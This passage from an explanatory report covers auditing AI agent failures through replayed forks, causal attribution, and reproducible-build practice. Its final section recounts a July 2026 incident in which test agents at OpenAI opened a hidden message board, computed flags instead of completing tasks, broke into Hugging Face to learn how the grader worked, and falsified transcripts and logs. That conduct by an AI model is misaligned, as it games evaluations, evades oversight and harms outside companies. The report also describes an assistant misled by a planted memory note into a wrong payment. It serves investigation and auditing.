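The forks also help estimate whether the actual payment depended on the note. Of every 34 forks that paid the wrong account when the note was present, at most about two would have done so without it. If the forks faithfully reproduce that morning, the chance that the real payment depended on the note is at least 32/34, or 94%. Both rates are uncertain, but if the true rates were 25% with the note and 7% without it, near the unfavourable ends of their 95% intervals, the chance would still be at least 72%.

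The experiment doesn't show that the note was the only cause, since the false account number had to come from somewhere. The result may not hold for other suppliers, whose invoices and notes differ, or for a different model that the provider may be serving next month. It also doesn't show that deleting the note is the best repair. The firm might do better to require a phone call before any payment to a new account, which would also help when no such note exists.

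### Methods that search for the responsible step

The auditor in this example already suspected a particular note. In a run with dozens of steps, an auditor first has to decide what to test, and several groups have tried to automate that choice.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests diagnoses of failed runs in systems where a lead agent makes plans and instructs other agents. A language model divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and picks the step that probably went wrong in each. It then writes a corrected instruction or plan. The software restores a checkpoint from just before that step, inserts the correction and runs the rest live, three times. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two runs but got almost no further. Most of the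 remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the correction.

| Source of the failed tasks | Attempts corrected | Runs that then succeeded | Diagnoses confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty (general assistance) | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
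| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The remaining diagnoses in the first three rows were partly confirmed, meaning the agents made progress but did not finish. On the mixed GAIA tasks, Ma and colleagues also tried two baselines that act only at the end of a run. In one, the model criticised and rewrote its final answer, and in the other, it passed its criticism to the agents for one more round. Neither baseline solved any of the 26 failed tasks.

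A fairer baseline would have restored the same checkpoints and rerun them without a correction, because some failed runs succeed on a second try. If an uncorrected rerun succeeded 30% of the time, a correction that had no effect would still pass the two-out-of-three test 22% of the time. In one inconclusive case, the lead agent told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added the tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer's corrections solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

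A correction that fixes a run doesn't necessarily identify what went wrong. An instruction to phone the supplier would have prevented the bad payment whether the cause was the note, the web page or a mistake by the model. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could repair the same failure, so they measure how many failures they repair instead of how often they name the right step. Human labels can be unreliable too. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from Who&When, a benchmark in which people marked the step responsible for each failure, they judged the label uncertain in 14. On the other 15, working from the transcript alone, GPT-4o picked the marked step 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%.

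Lin, Wang and colleagues, in *REFLECT* (2026), focus on silent failures, in which the agent finishes without an error but the result is wrong, as when the purchasing assistant reported a successful payment. Their method proposes a faulty step, reruns the agent with a patch matched to that diagnosis, and uses any change in the outcome to revise the diagnosis. It located the faulty step more accurately than other methods using the same auditing model on all four benchmarks tested, though the abstract gives no figures. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the patch is a repair message inserted into the saved conversation, and the controls include a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. DoVer's baselines lacked such controls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that the study doesn't measure how closely its restored conversations reproduce the original runs.

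*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software that chooses between models. In a model cascade, a small model answers first, and a router passes the question to a larger one if the answer looks doubtful. A faulty router might use information it shouldn't have yet, such as the correct answer. To test for this, Hu and colleagues rerun the router's decision with the same visible information and random numbers, but change one hidden item. A single changed decision shows that the router used the hidden item. The audit detected 99.8% of the faults the researchers planted, including reads of hidden information that the log didn't show, and raised no false alarms. A checker given only final answers, call counts and costs could not match this, because a valid run and an invalid one can have identical totals.

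Hu and colleagues can draw a conclusion from a single changed decision because they saved the models' answers in advance and controlled the remaining randomness. The purchasing assistant runs on a hosted model whose replies vary from call to call, so its auditor still has to compare groups of forks.

### Letting the model supply the alternatives

Hand-written corrections are weak evidence in one respect: the person or model writing them chooses what the agent should have done. *Causal Agent Replay* can also make such edits by forcing an action, replacing a tool result, editing the context or swapping the model. But its basic operation restores the exact context at a step, has the same model answer again, and lets the run continue, so every alternative is something the agent could have done.

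Redrawing the assistant's eleventh reply, which ordered the payment, is the same as running the forks that kept the note, and 66 of those 100 forks paid the right account. Redrawing the twelfth reply, which only reports the payment, would never change where the money went. Redrawing the fifth reply would also seem to prevent many bad payments, even if that step was irrelevant, because the run would redraw every later reply too, including the eleventh. The method therefore assigns the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance. In the invoice run, this is the eleventh reply. In the method's own example of a support agent tricked into giving a refund, it is the decision to refund, not the tool call that carried it out.

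The evidence for the method is thin so far. The tests use two small artificial systems in which the developer planted the causes, and they include no real agent failures or comparison with a competing method. In a three-step system, the method found the step that mattered. It does not handle real tools with side effects, so the auditor would still need stand-ins for them.

*Before the Fall* uses a related comparison to find where a run went wrong. It compares the failure rate of reruns from each point in a failed run with the failure rate of reruns from the start. Of 25 failures by small open-weight models on calendar, refund, email and inventory tasks, 13 had a later point from which failure became markedly more likely. In five, the agent was already prone to fail at the start. The other seven were too unstable to put in either group. Of 50 runs with a planted mild fault, 23 were unstable.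 Auditors should expect some runs to have no single step to blame, and report that instead of picking one.

Resampling a reply shows which step decided the outcome but not which part of the context influenced it. To find that out, the auditor still has to change the note.

### Causes that act only together

The note mattered only because the assistant had also read the false account number. The auditor could check this by running two more groups of forks in which the saved web page shows the correct number.

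| | Page shows the false number | Page shows the correct number |
|---|---|---|
| Note present | 34 of 100 pay the wrong account | 0 of 100 |
| Note absent | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Deleting the note removes 32 points and correcting the page removes 34. These sum to 66, although there were only 34 points to remove. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, avoids this double counting by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes can be introduced. If the false page comes first, it adds 2 points and the note then adds 32. If the note comes first, it adds nothing and the page then adds 34. The note's share is therefore (32 + 0)/2 = 16 points and the page's is (2 + 34)/2 = 18, which sum to 34.

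*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for an outcome among an agent's steps. In its second artificial system, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The correct share for each step is 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

With ten reads there are 1,024 combinations to test, or more than 100,000 forks at 100 per combination. *Causal Agent Replay* limits the number of forks by sampling random orders within a fixed budget, which gives wider intervals. An insurer deciding which repair to require should look at the table of rates itself, because you can't tell from the 16 and the 18 that either repair alone would prevent almost every bad payment. Redundant causes produce the opposite error. If an old email also described the supplier as trusted, deleting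 the note alone might change nothing, and the auditor could wrongly clear the note.

### Edits that leave an impossible past

Suppose the assistant's fourth reply said, "Our notes confirm that this is a trusted supplier." If the auditor deletes the note after the tenth read, that sentence stays in the context and refers to a missing note, a situation the real assistant would never have faced. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar mismatch when an experimenter corrects an error in an agent's history but doesn't repair the files the error damaged.

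A second option is to start the forks before the assistant reads its notes. Nothing in the context then refers to a missing note, but the assistant may open different emails and pages, and the recording won't include their contents. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a hosted model generate 56 of its calls again, 52 had already diverged from the original path, so each run yielded only about one call they could compare.

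Forks from after the tenth read measure how the note affected the payment decision, given everything the assistant had read. Forks from the beginning also include the note's effect on what the assistant chose to read. If the assistant normally phones suppliers it doesn't trust or checks the contact page, only forks from the beginning can show that the note made it skip this step.

Forks that stop at an unrecorded request have unknown outcomes but still belong in the count. If ten of the 100 forks without the note stop at such a request and two others pay the wrong account, the true rate of wrong payments without the note could be from 2% to 12%. That would be at least 22 points below the rate with the note. Leaving out the ten would hide this uncertainty and might remove the forks in which the assistant had become suspicious.

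Restoring an earlier version of the state is often better than leaving an empty space. In March, the supplier's note still told the assistant to phone before accepting any change of bank details. If the auditor restores that version and wrong payments almost disappear, the consolidation that dropped the instruction is the likely cause. The restored note is also more natural than an empty space, though the auditor might still need to regenerate the assistant's fourth reply.

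*When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search in several stages, changes one fact in a retrieved document and leaves the rest intact, so that the document still looks relevant. It then checks whether that wrong fact appears in the answer. The auditor could do the same by replacing the false account number on the saved page with a third number that appears nowhere else. Forks that pay the third number must have copied it from the page, while forks that still pay the original false number must have found it elsewhere, perhaps in an email.

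The auditor also has to put the altered text in the same part of the context as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models received identical wrong claims either as their own earlier reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the label raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 points. If the auditor moved the note from a memory result to a user message, the move alone might change the payment rate.

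### Assistants that notice the test

An assistant may also behave more carefully if it infers that it is in a test. If half the forks in each group noticed and always paid correctly, the rates of wrong payments would fall from 34% and 2% to 17% and 1%, halving the measured effect. The result is more misleading if only one group notices. For example, a clumsy deletion of the note could make the assistant suspicious, and the resulting drop in wrong payments would look like an effect of the note.

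Starting the forks after the tenth read also makes the assistant less likely to notice the test. Everything in the context up to then comes from the real morning, and the assistant chooses the account before it receives anything from the stand-in bank. Forks from an earlier point may have to rely on simulated tools, and the assistant could recognize the test from their answers. The OpenAI comparison of real and simulated endings suggests a check, which is to have a second model try to tell altered contexts from original ones. The group with the irrelevant note provides another check, since its edit is just as artificial. The auditor can also search the forks' reasoning for remarks about a test, but an assistant can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

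## What reproducible software builds and computational science offer

To check the auditor's forks, the insurer needs the same harness, the same snapshot and a rule for deciding whether a different result matters. Free software distributors and computational scientists have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade.

### Programs that match to the last bit

A compiler turns human-readable source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Most users download only the binary. Even if experts have read every line of the source, an attacker who controls the build machine can put something else in the binary. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had done this to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Its customers had installed the altered program as an ordinary signed update.

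A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. This definition comes from *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk about Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain. If a published program's build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes, without trusting the person who built it.

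Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading the source code is not enough. He described a three-step attack.

1. A programmer changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. The programmer adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
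3. The programmer compiles this altered compiler, installs the binary, and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the password program and the compiler is now clean, but every compiler built with the installed binary still carries the attack.

Reproducible builds don't stop this attack by themselves, because everyone who uses the bad compiler gets the same bad program. Root.cz's *Reprodukovatelná kompilace aneb Debian proti CIA*, a Czech article, describes a remedy called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source once with the suspect compiler and once with an unrelated, trusted one. The two results contain different machine instructions but should behave identically, because they come from the same source. The tester then uses each result to compile that source again. If the compiler is deterministic, the two final binaries should match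 exactly, and a mismatch suggests that the suspect compiler added something.

### Why two builds differ

The common causes of unreproducible builds and their usual fixes are simple. When Levsen listed the causes, he wrote "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice and then "all the rest".

| Cause | How it changes the result | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build tool writes the current time into the program, its manual or a compressed file | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last source change, or leave the date out |
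| File order | Another machine lists the same files in a different order, and the tool packs them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Build paths | The compiler saves the name of the directory that held the source | Build in the same directory, or substitute a fixed name |
| Tool versions and options | Another version of the compiler produces different instructions | Record the versions and install the same ones |
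| Random values and timing | The tool adds a random identifier, or parallel tasks finish in a different order | Fix the seed; make the tool wait for the tasks in a set order |

Debian's *reproducible builds*, a page of notes from 2013, shows how small the first steps were. Five maintainers had each volunteered a package, but none of the packages was reproducible yet. The fix for one package was to add the "-n" option to the compression program gzip, which stops it from storing a file's name and timestamp.

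The project has since written tools for finding such differences. One, disorderfs, shuffles the order in which a file system lists its files, so a build that depends on that order fails during testing. Another, diffoscope, unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ.

A rebuilder also has to know which tools the original builder used. Debian's packaging software has written a .buildinfo file for each build since the Stretch release, according to the Debian Wiki. A program called rebuilderd reads this file, recreates the environment it lists, builds the package again and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. Levsen counted five or six independent rebuilderd installations for Debian and asked for more, because otherwise users would have to trust him. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, describes a demonstration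 in which a Debian computer requests a signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it installs any package.

On 9 May 2026, rebuilderd reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release, and 98.3% of those that run on any processor. Debian's release team then made reproducibility compulsory. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Packages that already failed can stay for now.

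A second service, also run by Reproducible Builds, varies the build conditions to expose hidden dependencies. In June it reproduced 95.4% of the next release's packages for PC processors. OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов*, a Russian news report from May, gave 75.7% for the same release and processor type. The packages had hardly changed, but 21% of them failed to compile in May, compared with 0.9% in June. Among packages that compiled, the reproduction rates were 96.2% and 96.7%. Auditors who report a reproduction rate for agent runs should explain how they counted runs that crashed.

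### Signed statements about how a file was made

Outsiders can't rebuild a program if its owner keeps the source secret, but they can still ask for a provenance statement, a signed record of how someone produced a file. The open framework in-toto defines a common format for these statements. Each one contains the hashes of one or more files, the type of claim being made about them, and the claim itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a claim type for builds, which includes who ran the build, the instructions it started from, and the hashes of its inputs.

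SLSA also grades builds. The first level requires a provenance statement. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the build's own steps, so a malicious build script can't forge a statement.

The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false if the signer was compromised. Bastin and Galowicz therefore argue, in a paper that Reproducible Builds summarised in June, that matching hashes from independent builders protect better against tampering than provenance alone. They build their own software on two separate services and compare the results. In a paper from the same summary, Muto and Suzaki point out that rebuilding checks only the final file, so if every rebuilder uses the same wrong tool or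 input, they will all reproduce a compromised build. Their system records which files the build opened. A firm can use both methods, since they catch different failures.

The firm could use the same format for its recording of the invoice run, with the recording's hash as the subject and a list of the assistant's components as the claim. The statement would show that the firm vouched for this recording, but not that the recording was complete.

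### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Scientists define the terms for checking a result in different ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, defines three. *Repeatability* means the same team gets the same result again with the same set-up. *Reproducibility* means a different team gets it using the original team's materials, such as its code and data. *Replicability* means a different team gets it with materials it developed independently. Until 2020, the ACM used the last two terms the other way round, so their meanings may be swapped in older computer-science papers.

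A 2019 report by the United States National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine instead bases the distinction on data. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collected their own data.

In the ACM's terms, the auditor who runs the forks again next week is repeating them. The insurer who loads the auditor's snapshot and runs the auditor's script is reproducing them. If the insurer builds its own test with other suppliers and software, it is replicating the finding. Reproduction takes less work than replication, but it carries over any mistakes in the auditor's script. If the script counts a payment that the assistant held for approval as a wrong payment, the insurer will get the same inflated rate, much as everyone who uses Thompson's compiler gets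 the same bad program.

### Programs that stop running

Reproduction often fails much earlier, because the code doesn't run. A Jupyter notebook combines text, code and the code's saved results, so a reader can rerun the code and compare the results. In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub and attempted 863,878 executions. Only 24.1% finished without an error, and only 4.0% reproduced the saved results.

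Missing software packages and missing data files were common reasons for failure. Another was hidden state. A notebook's author can run its pieces of code in any order, and a variable stays in memory after the author deletes the line that created it, so the notebook can work for its author but fail for everyone else. Notes missing from a copy of an agent's memory store are the same kind of hidden state.

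Samuel and Mietchen (2024) repeated the exercise on published science in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*. They could install all the declared packages for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, 1,203 ran without errors and 879 (8.5% of the notebooks they ran) gave identical results. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because Samuel and Mietchen took only notebooks linked to papers and filtered them differently. A different result isn't necessarily wrong, since a notebook that prints how long a calculation took will almost never match its saved copy.

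Researchers often try to prevent such failures with a container, which packages a program with its libraries and most of the operating system's files. The finished package is called an image, and the short script that builds it is called a recipe. The recipe can stop working because it usually downloads packages from the internet on the day of the build. Henkel, Silva and colleagues reported in *Shipwright* (2021) that over a quarter of the recipes they examined on GitHub failed to build.

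Programs that were once fully reproducible can stop being so over time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a store for free Android apps. F-Droid had confirmed these versions as bit-identical when it published them between September 2018 and February 2026. The team could rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched exactly, so about 78% of all the versions were still reproducible, according to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026). Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed rebuilds.

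Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann studied a decade of packages from Nix, a package system that specifies every input to a build. They could rebuild nearly all the old packages, but the share of bit-identical results reached 93% only in 2024 and was much lower in the early years. The firm should therefore save the harness's container image as well as its recipe, and not count on rebuilding the image after a dispute that may take years.

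### What carries over to agents

Builders sometimes have to accept differences that don't matter. The Debian Wiki's *Reproducible installs* gives the example of two installation logs that are identical except for the timestamp on each line. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues tested this approach on a large scale with popular packages written in Python, the language of much agent software. They used two automatic rebuilding tools, and only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's matched the published files exactly. After applying explicit rules for discarding harmless differences, the researchers could establish that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent to the published files.

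The insurer needs similar rules to compare a replay of the invoice run with the recording. It can discard request identifiers and server response times. But a rule that blanks out every long string of digits, because most are identifiers, would also erase the account number. The auditor should write the rules before making the comparison, publish them with the finding, and keep the raw text so that others can apply stricter rules.

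Independent checking also carries over to agent audits. The insurer can act as a rebuilder for the harness by replaying the recording on its own machine and comparing the requests. Ideally, it should also write its own comparison and scoring programs, for the same reason that diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler.

The bit-for-bit comparison used for software builds doesn't work for replies that a provider samples afresh. Deterministic serving can make it work only if the firm hosts the model. The other obstacle is that the agent depends on outside services, while a build can run without them. A rebuilder can take old compiler versions from Debian's dated package archive and disconnect the machine from the internet, but a bank and the accounting service offer no archive of their old software.

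### Agreement within a stated tolerance

Where identical output is impossible, the auditor and the insurer can agree on how close their results have to be. In the forks that kept the old note, 34 of 100 paid the wrong account. Suppose the insurer runs 100 forks from the same snapshot and gets 29. The difference is 5 points, with a standard error of

√(0.34 × 0.66/100 + 0.29 × 0.71/100) ≈ 0.066.

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −6 to +16 points. Statisticians call two rates equivalent within a tolerance δ if this whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. The two results therefore agree within 20 points, but the data aren't enough to show that they agree within 15.

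This is a stricter standard than failing to find a significant difference, since small experiments can miss even a large one.

If both parties' true rate is *p*, the number of forks each of them needs for an 80% chance of showing agreement is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ².

At a rate of 34%, the auditor and the insurer each need 96 forks for a tolerance of 20 points, 171 for 15 points and 385 for 10 points. The insurer can't make up for a small original experiment by running more forks, because the auditor's 100 forks alone leave an uncertainty of about 8 points either way. If the two want a narrow tolerance, they have to agree on it before the audit.

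The right tolerance depends on the finding. If the insurer wants to know whether the note creates a serious risk, a tolerance of 20 percentage points may be tight enough, because rates of 14% and 54% would both be alarming. For the forks without the note, where 2% paid the wrong account, the same tolerance would accept a rate of 20%, so the insurer might allow only 5 points. The tolerance should also be in the manifest, since a party who picks it after seeing both results can choose one that gives the desired answer.

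### A manifest for the purchasing assistant

A manifest serves the same purpose as Debian's .buildinfo file, but some of its entries describe things outsiders cannot restore. The manifest below covers the forks that start just before the payment order. Its values are invented, and its hashes are shortened.

| Entry | Recorded value | Status | How the insurer checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Source commit `4e1b…`; container image `71c0…`, saved as a file | Pinned | Hashes match |
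| Standing instructions and tool definitions | `a93d…`, computed from the text in the model request | Pinned | Hashes match |
| Memory store | Snapshot `c7e8…`, with its index and saved query vectors | Pinned | Hashes match; the three reads return the same notes |
| Web pages | `d210…`, a WARC file of the four fetches | Pinned | Hashes match |
| Mailbox and ledger | Exports `58fa…` and `e06b…`, up to 09:01 on the 12th | Pinned as exports | Hashes match; entries agree with the recording |
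| Clock | 09:01:52 on the 12th | Pinned | The harness reports this time |
| Stand-in for the bank | Source commit `b3c9…` | Pinned | Hashes match |
| Test script, scoring rule, comparison rules | Source commit `19d4…` | Pinned | Hashes match; the insurer also scores the forks with its own program |
| Model | Requested and reported names; ten saved replies to each of 100 prompts | **Cannot be pinned** | Compare new replies with the saved ones |
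| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, as sent; no seed available | **Cannot be pinned** | Wrong-payment rate within 20 points with the note, 5 without |
| Accounting service's software | 64 saved requests with their answers | **Cannot be pinned** | Send the requests again; closed months should give the same answers |
| Live websites, mailbox and bank | None | **Cannot be pinned** | Forks may not contact them |

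The insurer should check the pinned entries first. If the memory snapshot has a different hash, the insurer can't conclude anything from a different payment rate until someone explains the mismatch. It should then compare the model's replies, because if that check fails, the forks would test a different model from the one the auditor tested.

The entry for the harness contains a commit, an identifier computed from the exact contents of the source, because a version label can mislead. When Li, Jiang and colleagues traced 2,984 Python packages to their source code, the usual method of following version labels failed for 15% of them.

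A manifest is useful even if nobody repeats the audit. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that recording the tools used in a build helps people find out whether it used a compromised one, even when they can't confirm that the output is identical. If a library in the harness turns out next year to contain malicious code, the firm can search its manifests for every run that used it, which may include the invoice run.

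## When the record is incomplete or falsified: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Searching the firm's manifests turns up only recorded runs, and matching hashes can't show whether a recording was already missing a step or contained a false result when the firm hashed it. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and outside investigators had to work from records with missing steps and false results.

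### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but they shared a store of software packages, and some found that they could leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which mostly happened between 11 and 13 July.

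These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to compute any task's flag without breaking in. Their reasoning shows they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject computed flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and some tried to falsify their transcripts to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, so the computed flags would have passed.

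The investigators' two main records were a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing an agent's trajectory and reasoning, and a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Because the board was separate from the transcripts, they could check each record against the other.

### How much of the record survived

The investigators first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion steps. To test whether these were enough, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25%. It then searched for every agent that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the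 investigators already had. Without the board, the investigators could hardly have known that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

Wijk and colleagues repeated the test on the larger set and found the exact tool call behind 93 of 100 messages. By their count, they also found the agent behind six more, though their published breakdown adds up to 101, perhaps because one message fits two categories. They conclude that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

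Most transcripts were missing small parts. Some ended too early, and others lost activity when the agent's container reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the transcript from that point on, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned messages that it had written but did not remember sending. The same mismatch can lead a restored agent to pay an invoice twice. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after joining the board.

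The board had gaps too. On 6 July, after an outage and a security alert, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased the messages on the old one. The investigators saw one transcript and no messages from before the switch. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step in the incident had occurred between 26 June and 6 July.

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day as theirs, complicates this. In it, OpenAI says it preserved the old store's data on 5 July and quotes a message from 12 May, so at least part of the earlier record still exists. OpenAI also describes agents using administrator access to run commands on the store during those ten days and sharing credentials through the board. OpenAI may be right that none of this was critical to the later attack, but outsiders can't check that without the messages.

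Agents might also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues found attempts by agents to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded, and they think significant alteration is unlikely. They mention that agents had the access to do it on 19 July. By OpenAI's timeline, however, the store accepted a forged administrator credential from agents on 13 July, so the opportunity may have lasted a week.

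### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave rough start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a web server's response, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly.

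Suppose an agent saw the time as 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100. Step 60 is a third of the way between them, so the method puts it at 10:10. If step 41 was a download that took 25 minutes, step 60 really happened at about 10:27.

To measure the error, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

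The two reports can also be checked against each other. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on 10 July, and that agents first read a file from a Hugging Face server at about 4:40 the next morning and first ran their own code there at about 16:00. OpenAI gives 9:41, 4:38 and 16:07. The agreement is reassuring, although OpenAI's report is not fully independent because it drew partly on the investigators' work.

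The reports differ more on what happened at those times. OpenAI says 14 of the credentials worked, while Wijk and colleagues say two did. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00. They say the agent that started the board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries there and had made some as tests, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as a message. An investigator with only one of these accounts would have had no reason to question it.

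### Tool calls that never happened as recorded

At least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, contain tool calls that the agents falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test of this kind. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out.

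A falsified transcript accurately records what the model received but is wrong about what the computer did. An auditor could replay it, and every request would match its hash, because the false result was in the context. If the purchasing assistant had falsified its ledger read in the same way, the recording would show the ledger returning an account number when no query had reached the accounting service. An auditor could discover this from the service's own log, but not from a replay.

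Many agents also edited or deleted log files inside their containers. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded them by another mechanism. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in its transcript.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts. The two statements may be compatible, since OpenAI's appears in a passage about its review of past training runs and may refer to other runs or logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report addresses the difference, so someone with access to both sets of logs would have to resolve it.

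### Using the suspect as the analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest on an internal research model. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use, and the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages.

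Wijk and colleagues report several problems with their analysis agents. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying by the analysis agents but doubt they would have caught it.

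An analyst also tends to miss what nobody has asked it to look for. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators came across them later and ran a dedicated search, which found the 96 cases but missed several they already knew about. They could use such misses to estimate the total. For example, if a search finds eight of ten known cases and raises no false alarms, the 96 suggest a total of about 120. This assumes that the known cases are as easy to find as the unknown ones, which is doubtful because people tend to notice the easy ones. A better test would be to plant falsified calls of varying subtlety in clean transcripts and count how many the analyst finds.

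The investigators' own records are also incomplete. They list "some other sweeps we no longer recall" among their early searches, lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they describe, and did not check what context a classifier had received when it sorted messages by topic. They disclose these gaps, and much of this happened because they could not return to the data after leaving OpenAI's offices. Even with the same transcripts, a second party could not repeat their analysis step by step. An auditor who uses AI analysts should record the analysts' prompts, inputs and replies as carefully as those of the agent under investigation.

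### Nobody reran the agents

The investigators could not query the research model that drove the attack. They quote OpenAI as saying that after the incident the company "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted [the model] from research access". OpenAI's report says that the company stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, moved the affected checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers could reach, and began changing the encryption keys. The weights therefore still exist, and OpenAI could in principle run them again. Neither report describes anyone restarting an agent from a saved state.

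The findings about why agents joined the attack therefore come from reading what they wrote. Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, and 97 of the 100 had mentioned access to the grader or information about it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection applies to this result, because an interest shared by nearly every agent on the board can't explain why one joined and another did not.

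Investigators could test this without touching any outside system by forking runs from just before an agent joined and removing the board's messages about Hugging Face from half of the forks. For most agents, the test would need the research model. But 122 of the 1,196 transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators were already using, so they could have tried the test on those if there had been time.

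After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It says the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses in its products. The result is hard to interpret because the report doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, and it attributes the fall to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. OpenAI also changed the harness and the instructions together, so the test can't separate their effects.

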